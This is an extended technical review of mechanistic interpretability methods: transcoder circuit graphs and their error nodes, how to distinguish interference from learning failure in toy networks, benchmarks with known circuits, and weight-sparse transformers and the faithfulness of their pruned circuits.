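The large gap in replacement scores comes almost entirely from path length. If every step had the same chance of avoiding an error node, a whole path would avoid them with a probability of about $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$ for the cross-layer transcoder and $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$ for the others, close to the actual scores. The calculation is rough, partly because the paper illustrates the scores and the path lengths with different prompts, but Shi and colleagues also suggest that shorter paths pass through fewer error nodes.

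Shorter paths are easier to read but may not match the steps the model takes. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapses into features at layer 1. The per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph describes the mechanism less accurately even though it scores better.

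A replacement score of 0.61 means that 39% of the path strength runs into an error node. The score doesn't measure whether anyone can interpret the features, so the analyst may not understand all of the other 61%. The simplified diagrams in the paper are even smaller than the graphs used to calculate these scores. The researchers chose not to measure how much of the behaviour the diagrams account for, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as "this is a math problem".

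The method also fails on some prompts in ways the average does not show. In one example, a user disguises a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph cannot show where the refusal came from. Safety researchers would most want to understand prompts like this, but the transcoder had probably seen little similar text.

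In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Shi and colleagues note that this estimate is the researchers' own judgment, which they found hard to quantify precisely.

### How replacement errors build up

In the largest transcoders, the average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, relative to the size of the MLP outputs. Errors of that size at one layer might be tolerable, but each layer also passes its errors on. Suppose a separate transcoder $T_\ell$ replaces each MLP $F_\ell$, and leave attention aside. If $h_\ell$ is the original stream and $\delta_\ell$ is how far the replacement has drifted from it, then

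$$\delta_{\ell+1} = \delta_\ell + \underbrace{T_\ell(h_\ell + \delta_\ell) - T_\ell(h_\ell)}_{\text{response to earlier errors}} + \underbrace{T_\ell(h_\ell) - F_\ell(h_\ell)}_{\text{new error}}.$$

If each of 17 layers added a new error of size 1 in the same direction and earlier errors had no further effect, the total error would be 17. If each layer also enlarged the existing error by 10%, the total would be about 40. A layer's effect on the existing error is hard to predict because the transcoders were trained only on the original model's activations, and accumulated errors make their inputs unlike those activations.

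Error nodes cancel the new error at every layer, so the drift stays at zero on the original prompt. They do not make $T_\ell$ respond to changes as $F_\ell$ does. When the researchers changed the same activations in the local replacement model and the original model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and much worse on size, even though they reconstruct the activations better. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size.

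The graphs still predict the effects of ablation fairly well. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of ablating the first in the original model. Testing a single direct edge with attention frozen provides little evidence, because the intervention uses the same linear weights as the edge and is almost bound to agree with it. A more informative test is whether changing one feature has the predicted effect two or more steps later. To change the model's answer in such tests, the researchers often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its original value, because setting it to zero did too little. They take this as a sign that their interventions only partly capture the mechanisms.

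### What frozen attention patterns leave out

When attention patterns are frozen, a circuit graph shows the information that a head copies between positions, but not why the head attends to those positions. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer "Sally". It omits the reason for attending to that word, which is probably that it followed an earlier "Aunt".

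The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended has the same problem. It traces the answer "B" to a feature for text following "(b)", but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Further experiments found three "correct answer" features that play a crucial role, presumably by directing attention.

Freezing attention patterns doesn't lower a graph's scores, because a frozen pattern is not an error node and an edge that runs through an attention head counts as explained. A graph could therefore have a replacement score close to 1 and still omit the step that produced the answer. Analysts could attribute each attention score to pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position. With 100 active features at each position, each head would have 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions.

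Circuit graphs also omit inactive features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and facts suppress "can't answer" features. If the model answers a question because the "can't answer" features are off, the graph doesn't include them unless the analyst already suspects their role and adds them.

### Replications and later graphs

A good way to check a graph is to compare it with a circuit that researchers have already worked out by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for GPT-2's completion of "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found in 2023 that certain neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder that preserved the model's top token 59% of the time, and the resulting graph did contain features that respond to larger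 numbers in a sequence.

But these features did not behave like the known neurons. The feature with the strongest effect on the answer "18" promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 after a starting year of 90. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14. The analysis selected the features with a single prompt and examined them one at a time, and many such features together might still perform the full comparison. Even so, a transcoder can give plausible features for a task while dividing the computation differently from the model's neurons.

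*Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open library for building such graphs, which makes the method easier to repeat. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the graphs to diffusion models, again with nodes for the MLP errors. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* groups features automatically and reports a replacement score of about 0.53 and completeness of about 0.83 on two circuits for naming capital cities. These scores are for selected subgraphs, so they aren't comparable with the scores for full graphs.

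For long conversations, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained autoencoders on the average activation over each turn instead of on single tokens. In a 14-turn conversation that ended in repetitive nonsense, they traced the output back through a feature for jailbreak attempts to earlier turns about nuclear weapons and AI safety. Tracing with token-level features led instead to "chemical compound names" and "JSON". Averaging also discards a lot of information. The turn-level autoencoder's normalised error was 0.10 on turn averages but 1.80 on individual tokens, which is worse than always predicting zero. Its edge weights also matched the effects of interventions less closely than token-level ones, and the match weakened for all the graphs as conversations grew longer.

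Analysts can avoid reconstruction error by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons. Der and colleagues note that Arora and others did this in 2026. This approach removes the error nodes but brings back the polysemantic units that sparse dictionaries were meant to replace. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) instead keeps the error nodes and feeds their total and average influence, along with other properties of the graph, to a classifier that checks a model's reasoning for mistakes.

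## Telling interference apart from a circuit the network never learned

With a perfect tool, a circuit graph would have no error nodes, but the network could still fall short of the idealised circuit because of interference or because it failed to learn the circuit. These can leave residuals of the same size, so an analyst has to look at when the errors occur and how they respond to changes in the inputs or the network.

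### Two gaps

The implementation gap is the difference between the idealised circuit and the network. Interference and learning failure contribute to it, and a better tool cannot reduce it. Recovery error contributes only to the explanation gap, which is the difference between the explanation and the network.

If the explanation is just the idealised circuit, the two gaps are equal. They differ when the explanation also describes the network's flaws or contains mistakes of its own. Suppose a network is meant to copy three features but stores them in two dimensions. When features 1 and 2 are both active at value 1, it returns ½ for each. When only feature 3 is active, it copies it correctly. The table gives both gaps, as squared errors, for three explanations.

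| Explanation | Right answer | Network's output | Predicted output | Implementation gap | Explanation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network copies all three features | 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It copies them, with known overlaps | 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, 0 | ½, ½, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| It copies only features 1 and 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

An analyst might get the explanation in the bottom row by using a dictionary with no latent for feature 3. The network would then seem never to have learned to copy that feature, although it copies the feature perfectly.

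Unexplained activation variance and the share of graph paths measure only the explanation gap. To measure the implementation gap, the analyst needs to compare the network's output with a correct answer, which exists for toy tasks and sums but not for most ordinary text.

### Three features in two dimensions

Network A, the network in the table, stores three features along unit vectors 120° apart, so every pair has a dot product of −½. It reads them out with $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h)$. Network B gives features 1 and 2 a dimension each and always returns 0 for feature 3. Each feature is independently 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise.

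| Active features | Probability | A's squared error | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(1-p)^3$ | 0 | 0 |
| One | $3p(1-p)^2$ | 0 | 1 if it is feature 3 |
| Two | $3p^2(1-p)$ | 0.5 | 1 if feature 3 is one of them |
| Three | $p^3$ | 3 | 1 |

With all three features active, A's directions cancel, and as Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder could tell this input from an empty one. The expected errors are

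$$E_A = 1.5\,p^2(1-p) + 3p^3 = 1.5\,p^2(1+p), \qquad E_B = p.$$

At *p* = 0.05, A's error is about 0.0039 and B's is 0.05. At *p* = 0.10, the errors are 0.0165 and 0.10. Doubling *p* roughly quadruples A's error because A fails only when features are active together. It exactly doubles B's error because B fails whenever feature 3 is active.

A at *p* = 0.17 has about the same error as B at *p* = 0.05, so the size of the error alone would not be enough to identify the network.

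Network B may also be the result of good training. When features are common enough (*p* above about 0.46), dropping feature 3 gives a lower error than storing all three features in two dimensions, as A does. The threshold falls to 1/3 if B returns feature 3's average value instead of 0.

### Tests on the network

The example suggests four tests, which give the following results in simple cases.

| Test | Interference | Learning failure |
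|---|---|---|
| Inputs with one active feature | Little or no error | Errors whenever the input calls for the missing part |
| Twice the feature density | About four times the error | About twice the error |
| A wider network, trained on the same task | The error shrinks | The error stays |
| A new random seed | Different features disturb each other | The same part is missing |

Every one of them can mislead.

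The triangle is unusually favourable for single features because all its overlaps are negative and the ReLU removes them. In the pentagon without a bias, a single feature at value 1 adds a false signal of 0.309 to each of its two neighbours, for a squared error of 0.19. With five such features, the expected error is about 0.95*p* for small *p*, so doubling *p* roughly doubles the error, as in Network B. With a linear readout, even the triangle would make errors on single features.

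An analyst who knows the directions can still tell these cases apart by where the errors appear. The pentagon adds false signals to inactive features, in amounts that match the dot products, while Network B returns nothing for an active feature.

A learning failure can also look like interference. Suppose a network should signal French recipes but never learned to combine "French" with "recipe", so it always returns 0. It fails only when both features are active, which happens with probability $p^2$, so doubling *p* quadruples its error. Testing other pairs of features would help distinguish the two causes, because interference should affect any pair whose directions overlap, while a learning failure of this kind affects only the pairs that the task combines.

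The factor of four assumes that features occur independently. If features 1 and 2 always occur together, Network A makes an error every time they appear, so its error grows in proportion to the feature density *p*. The analyst should also keep the network fixed and change only the inputs, because a network retrained at the new density might arrange its features differently, as the toy models of Elhage and colleagues did.

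If both networks were widened to three dimensions, Network A could store its features at right angles and make no errors. But Network B might also learn feature 3, if it dropped that feature for lack of room. So if an error disappears in a wider network, we know that width mattered, but not which fault the narrow network had. It is more informative if the error remains, because that points to the training data or the training method.

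The same reasoning applies to the four-number networks of Gross and colleagues, which copy small numbers badly. One could retrain them on the same data with 64 dimensions instead of 32, and separately keep 32 dimensions but add more training inputs where every number is small. If only the extra examples fix the problem, the original networks probably never learned to copy small numbers. If either change alone fixes it, both causes probably contributed, since a narrow network may need more examples before it uses any of its capacity for rare inputs.

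When Olah and colleagues trained a toy network from two different seeds, the real weights matched but the interference weights did not. In Network A, the interference would probably match too. Its triangle has the lowest total overlap possible for three directions of equal length in a plane, so a well-trained network should end up with the same overlaps from any seed, only rotated. Network B could drop a different feature each time if all three are equally important. Comparing seeds is therefore useful mainly when many arrangements are about equally good.

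### Changing the dictionary

To test for recovery error, the analyst instead keeps the network fixed and changes the tool, so any change in the residual must come from the tool. If a second dictionary finds a direction for feature 3, and changing the activations along it changes the third output, the network learned to copy that feature and the first dictionary missed it.

A residual that stays the same is weaker evidence, because similar tools can share a fault such as absorption. Comparing accounts from different kinds of tools, such as one based on an autoencoder and one based on neurons, is a better test. A smaller residual is also inconclusive, since splitting features can reduce a dictionary's residual.

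### Networks with known circuits

These tests are easiest to check on networks whose circuits researchers already know. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program directly into transformer weights. The compiler gives each variable its own dimensions, at right angles to all the others. A compiled network therefore has no interference, and it cannot have a learning failure because nobody trained it. Apart from small approximations in some numerical steps, anything an explanation of the network leaves out is recovery error.

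The researchers then added superposition by training one matrix to compress the residual stream, with all other weights frozen. They trained it to preserve the final output and the output of every layer. In a program that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", the stream could shrink from 14 dimensions to 6 without hurting performance. In an 8-dimensional version, the variables that the calculation depends on mostly kept their own dimensions, the position variables shared dimensions, and the indicators for irrelevant tokens disappeared. The compressed network shared dimensions like Network A and dropped features like Network B, and neither changed the answer much.

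A compressed sorting program sorted almost perfectly, but the outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The researchers examined each layer and traced the difference to a change of method. The original has a separate indicator for each position that a number could move to, whereas the compressed network seems to store the position as a single number. An analyst could easily mistake this difference for interference, since the compression forces variables to share dimensions. By the definition used here, it is a learning failure even though the answers are right, because the network learned a different method from the idealised circuit.

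### Training a network to follow a circuit

Compiled weights are also unrealistic, since most of them are zero. Interchange intervention training instead uses gradient descent to make an ordinary transformer implement a known program. Suppose the program adds three numbers by computing $a+b$ and then adding $c$. The researcher runs it on 2, 3, 4, but replaces $a+b$ with 6, its value on another input, 5, 1, 7. The program returns 6 + 4 = 10. Training makes the same replacement in the component assigned to $a+b$ and penalises the transformer if it does not return 10.

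This method never tests the components outside the circuit. Suppose a network should return $3x+2$, and the assigned component does so, but two other components add $x$ and $-x$. Their contributions cancel in every test of the assigned component, yet changing either one alone would change the answer. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore introduced a strict version with three terms:

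$$L = L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{swap}} + \lambda L_{\text{strict}}.$$

The first loss term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises wrong responses to replacements inside the circuit, and the third penalises any change in the answer when a component outside the circuit receives activity from another input. Some outside components still had large effects on the output after ordinary interchange training, but they had very little effect after strict training.

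The benchmark contains 86 small transformers trained in this way. Their circuits are probably close to the intended ones but may not be identical. When Gupta and colleagues set components outside the circuit to zero (zero ablation), instead of giving them activity from another input, some of those components affected the output. The researchers say that the circuits may not be entirely true, although many in the field consider zero ablation unreliable.

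Even training aimed directly at a circuit often fails. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) applied the strict method to 30 more programs, and 21 of the resulting networks did not reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. Another program took too long to compile, leaving eight usable networks. Discarding the failures makes sense for a benchmark, but it removes most of the cases that could be used to test a diagnosis of learning failure.

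Cases of interference are scarce too. Each transformer in the original benchmark performs one task, which Gupta and colleagues think involves too few features for superposition. A follow-up project trained transformers in which several known circuits, such as one that checks brackets and one that removes repeated letters, share one MLP. The training also replaced the activity of unused components in random groups, because testing them one at a time might let two components learn to back each other up. The aim was to produce polysemantic neurons, but the project ended before anyone checked for them. If an autoencoder failed to find the expected features in such a network, either the autoencoder or the network's training could be at fault.

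### How well circuit-finding methods recover the answer

Researchers can also use known circuits to test how reliable automatic circuit-finding methods are. ACDC tries removing connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effects of all connections at once, and its variant EAP-IG averages gradients at several points. Edge-wise subnetwork probing learns which connections to keep while preserving the network's behaviour.

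Tan and colleagues tested these methods and two of their own on 16 networks. The usual score, AUROC, is roughly the probability that a method ranks a random true connection above a random false one. The best methods had a median score of about 0.95. The median network has 262 possible connections, and the median circuit contains 5.7% of its network's connections, which would be about 15 of the 262. At a score of 0.95, a true connection in such a network would still rank below about 12 false ones on average.

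Results are much lower when the methods can select no more connections than the true circuit has. The behaviour score in the table averages faithfulness over circuits of many sizes, not just these small ones.

| Method | Selected connections that are true (median) | True connections found (median) | Behaviour score (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 71% | 56% | 0.96 |
| EAP-IG | 58% | 58% | 0.95 |
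| EAP | 60% | 59% | 0.83 |
| Edge-wise subnetwork probing | 50% | 47% | 0.95 |

Subnetwork probing preserves behaviour much better than EAP but finds fewer of the true connections. As Tan and colleagues note, a circuit can preserve behaviour without containing the right connections. *CircuitKIT* (2026) adds that a circuit's faithfulness depends on the kind of ablation, and that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of methods.

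If a search misses about half of the true connections in small networks, which probably contain little superposition, its failure to find a connection in a larger network doesn't show that the network never learned it. However, the benchmark networks may be harder for some methods than real networks are. Gupta and colleagues found that strict training leaves very small gradients, which could put EAP and subnetwork probing at a disadvantage.

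### Restricted and excluded loss

An analyst can replace parts of the network with idealised versions instead of searching for a circuit. If the network contains the idealised circuit, it should still perform well, and may perform better once the other parts are removed.

The best-known example is Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They studied one-layer transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. In the idealised circuit, the network represents each number as positions on several circles and adds by rotating. The logit for a possible answer *c* is

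$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a + b - c)\right).$$

Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer. With a single frequency *k*, the closest wrong answer would score only about 0.0015 less. The main network uses five frequencies, and a wrong answer that scores well on one usually scores badly on another.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
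| Remove everything but the five frequencies from the logits | $0.7 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the logits with the fitted sum of cosines | $0.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The sum of cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits, and the network does slightly better without the other 5%. The idealised circuit is therefore present, but these results do not show whether the remainder is interference or something else.

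Nanda and colleagues also used the circuit to study grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples long before it learns to handle new ones. They defined restricted loss as the loss when the logits contain only a constant and the terms for $a+b$ at the five frequencies. They defined excluded loss as the loss on the training examples after removing only those frequencies from the logits.

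| Passes through the training data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

In the middle period, the falling restricted loss shows that the circuit is already forming, and the rising excluded loss shows that the network is coming to depend on it for the training examples too. The network still fails on new inputs, so an analyst who looked only at test loss would conclude that it had not begun to learn the circuit.

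Late in this period, some of the errors come from a second circuit that pushes towards different answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the general method as heavily hampered by "noise" from the memorised one. The implementation gap can therefore include more than interference between features of one circuit. Weight decay later removes the memorised solution, and test loss drops.

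Both measures require the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. The measures therefore can't show whether an unfamiliar network is developing a circuit that nobody has identified. Restricted loss also makes the network's task easier, because it removes signals that don't depend on $a+b$. A low value shows that the circuit's signal is present, but the network may not yet be able to use it when the other signals remain.

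### When the replacement formula is wrong

A replacement can also fail because the analyst's formula is wrong. This happened in a study of a one-layer transformer trained to subtract two-digit numbers. After predicting the sign, the network has to give the difference between *a* and *b*. One attention head attends to the larger number and another to the smaller. The analyst approximated the input to each neuron, before its ReLU, by

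$$m(a-b) + c + A_1\cos(\omega a + \phi_1) + A_2\cos(\omega b + \phi_2),$$

with *a* and *b* swapped whenever *b* is larger. The analyst replaced the parts of the network one stage at a time and tested each version on all 10,000 problems.

| What the analyst replaced | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.018 | 99.94% |
| Neuron inputs, with the formula above | 0.022 | 99.92% |
| Neuron outputs, with a second formula | 2.496 | 19.79% |
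| Neuron outputs, with one term of the second formula multiplied by 2π | 0.091 | 98.79% |

Replacing the attention patterns with perfectly sharp ones slightly reduced the loss, to 0.017. The unmodified network is almost always right, so the drop in accuracy to 19.79% does not show that it failed to learn subtraction. The explanation gap was large because the second formula gave too little weight to the product of two cosines. Multiplying that term by 2π restored most of the accuracy, but this only corrects the fit, because the analyst had no derivation for the factor.

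High explained variance would not have guaranteed a good replacement. In an earlier attempt, the analyst fitted a more detailed formula to each head's contribution to the neurons. The formula explained about 97% or more of the variation overall, but dropping one term that looked minor increased the loss more than tenfold.

A replacement that preserves the network's behaviour may still not explain it faithfully. For Shi and colleagues, a faithful explanation must also predict the results of interventions that the analyst did not use to build it.

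### Heuristics mistaken for an algorithm

The small networks above learned something close to a clean algorithm, but *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found a different method in larger language models. In Llama3-8B, the paper identified a circuit for prompts such as "226 − 68 =" with a faithfulness of 0.96. About 200 neurons in each of the 16 middle and late layers were enough to compute the answers.

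Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers or to a number of a certain size. The right answer gets the highest score because many such rules each add a little to it. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule.

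They tested the account by switching off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts where the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. The model often still answered correctly, partly because several rules support each answer.

The better explanation for Llama3-8B's subtraction mistakes is that it never learned to subtract digit by digit. An analyst who assumed it had might attribute them to interference in that algorithm. The faithfulness score could not reveal the wrong assumption, because it measures which components matter and not what method they carry out. Nikankin and colleagues also selected only prompts that the model answers correctly, on which digit-by-digit subtraction and a collection of rules give the same answer.

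The model doesn't seem to have learned a clean algorithm earlier and then lost it. In Pythia-6.9B, the rules were already the main method at the earliest stage of training when its arithmetic was good. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every later stage. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) also found that neurons in three Llama models largely follow the same rules whether a question is written in symbols, words or computer code, though less so for division.

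Interference may still contribute to the mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones. More rules applied to the prompts with wrong answers on average, but the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. Some neurons fail to respond when their rule applies, and others barely raise the score of the right number. Either failure could result from incomplete learning or from sharing neurons with other tasks, and the comparison does not show which.

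The researchers also acknowledge that the categories are partly their own choice. A neuron that responds to even numbers could equally be part of a circuit based on waves, since evenness is a pattern with period 2. Feucht and colleagues found representations with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in a related model, so the two accounts may partly describe the same neurons.

### Where the tests fail in large models

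In a large language model, nobody can supply an input with exactly one active feature, because the features are unknown and many are probably active at once. Making one feature more common in the text also changes which other features appear with it. Retraining the model at a greater width or with a new seed is expensive, and the results may differ for reasons unrelated to superposition.

Changing two features inside the model is more practical. Tan and colleagues define the interaction between two changes as

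$$I = \delta_{12} - \delta_1 - \delta_2,$$

where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the effects of making each change alone and $\delta_{12}$ is the effect of making both. Starting from an empty input in Network A, turning on feature 1 raises its own readout by 1, turning on feature 2 leaves that readout at 0, and turning on both raises it by ½. The interaction is −½. In Network B, it is 0 for every pair. But a useful AND also produces an interaction, so the analyst still has to know which features the model is supposed to combine. The test also needs the right feature directions, and errors in the dictionary could create interactions or hide them.

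The idealised circuit is also a guess. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit, and they found 85 that each perform the task perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Two different algorithms for XOR also matched the network perfectly under interventions, in 159 ways altogether.

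An analyst who chose one of these algorithms could therefore report no implementation gap even if the other described the network equally well. In these experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network but fell when the network had to perform several tasks, up to about four. A language model performs very many tasks, which may rule out many alternatives, but nobody can list the candidates for a network of that size.

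The analyst also has to know exactly what task the network learned. In the compressed-computation dispute, an accidental mixing of the labels looked like computation in superposition.

Finally, both faults can occur together. Suppose a network stores three features in a triangle, like Network A, and drops a fourth. Its expected error is

$$E = p + 1.5\,p^2(1+p),$$

which is 0.054 at *p* = 0.05 and 0.117 at *p* = 0.10. The error slightly more than doubles, so the density test would suggest a pure learning failure and miss the interference. Fitting $E = ap + bp^2$ to the two exact values gives *a* ≈ 0.99 and *b* ≈ 1.7, which reveals both parts. In a real model, correlated features, positive overlaps and missing ANDs would all change these coefficients, so the same fit would not separate the faults.

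Correcting a learning failure can also increase interference. If further training taught this network its fourth feature without adding a dimension, the four directions would overlap more than the three did. The total residual might then fall only slightly, or even rise, although the network had learned the missing part of the circuit.

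## Reducing the residual with sparse weights or parameter decomposition

Most of the tools described so far look for features in a trained network's activations. One newer line of research instead trains a new network whose weights are mostly zero, which leaves fewer connections to explain. Another looks for parts in the weights of an already trained network.

Researchers use sparse weights and parameter decomposition partly because a transcoder may reproduce a layer's output without working the way the layer does. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares this to sorting a list, which many algorithms can do.

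### Training with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They lowered the share they kept over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

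A neuron with few connections can read from only a few channels (single coordinates) of the residual stream, so training favors keeping each feature in a few channels. Unlike in an ordinary transformer, the stream can't be rotated freely, because a rotation would make most of the zero weights nonzero. The researchers could also widen the network while holding the number of nonzero weights constant, which provides more dimensions for the features.

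They then looked for circuits in 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. A node in these circuits is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To prune the network for a task, they gave each node $i$ a switch $s_i$, either 0 or 1, and replaced its activation $x_i$ by

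$$s_i x_i + (1 - s_i)\,\bar{x}_i,$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average over the training text. A search then set the switches to minimise

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i s_i,$$

and kept the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, usually 0.15. At that loss, the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.

At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP produces two signals at the opening quote, one for any quote mark and one that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the quote and copies the second to the end of the string.

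Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so a model that works this way should treat a long nested list as flat. The unpruned model makes this error. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made it close a flat list with two brackets. These errors are good evidence for the circuit because they occur in the whole network, on inputs not used in the pruning.

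### The cost of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. GPUs multiply dense matrices quickly, but scattered zeros don't speed them up much. In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both circuit size and predictions, but Gao and colleagues could not yet scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

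In exchange, the analyst can read the network's own neurons and channels, so no dictionary introduces recovery error. Gao adds in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that sparse weights are a simple way to ensure there are no interference weights, though at a "terrible cost". The claim about interference holds if each neuron or channel counts as one feature. But in the harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, so some interference between features probably remains.

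*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tested single weights instead of circuits. An automated pipeline used a language model to write a short description of when a weight matters, then checked the description on new text. It succeeded for 17 to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models and 5 to 9% in two dense ones. Sparsity helped, but the pipeline still failed for most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models.

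The largest gap is now between the sparse network and the dense one that people use. To close it, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's quote-type signal and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quote. A second test worked less well. Each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so it reintroduces recovery error.

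Removing weights from a finished dense model takes less compute, but it may not simplify the computation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) did this to image-recognition transformers and found that their weights became more modular but their circuits did not shrink. At equal fidelity, with the normalisation step held fixed, the circuits in four pruned models included a larger share of the nodes than those in the original, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points.

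### Whether the pruned circuits are faithful

Pruning can also introduce errors. Drori repeated the experiment in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, using two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two language tasks. On a third task, distinguishing questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

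Drori then tried pruning for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when" and the same sentence about Leo with "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, so pruning had presumably built the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

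Circuits for sensible tasks had similar problems. In one, an attention head attended equally to every token, although it attended strongly to the name in the full model. One node responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned model.

Another test involved predicting the pronoun in sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pruning prompts always paired names of opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the pronoun to the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model is right 81% of the time when both names have the same gender, so it must mostly match the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

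Normalisation explains part of this. Pruning removes most of what the layers write, and the final normalisation step then scales up the rest, so a few nodes can produce a confident answer. Holding the scaling factors at their original values made the circuits much larger. It improved the results on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened them in another.

Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, so these failures may not all apply to the original circuits. Drori found that using averages gave much larger circuits, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task, and thinks these circuits may have been more faithful. One commenter on the post had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues had argued that setting nodes to their averages was unlikely to make a network look more interpretable than it is, because pushing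 activations away from normal values should usually hurt performance. The nonsense task weakens that argument, because the search can find the rare removals that help.

The bracket circuit is better supported than the 16-fold figure, because predictions based on it held in the unpruned model. Drori criticizes the pruning, not the sparse training, so the obvious next step is to repeat the size comparison with a more faithful pruning method.

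In a reply, a researcher working on parameter decomposition suggested a way to test whether a circuit leaves out nodes that matter. Suppose three nodes add 5, −5 and 1 to the logit of the right answer, for a total of 1. A circuit containing only the first node scores 5, which is better than the full model. A second search can then switch discarded nodes back on, choosing those that lower the score most. Restoring the second node brings the score down to 0, so that node was part of the computation.

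### Sparse connections between dictionary features

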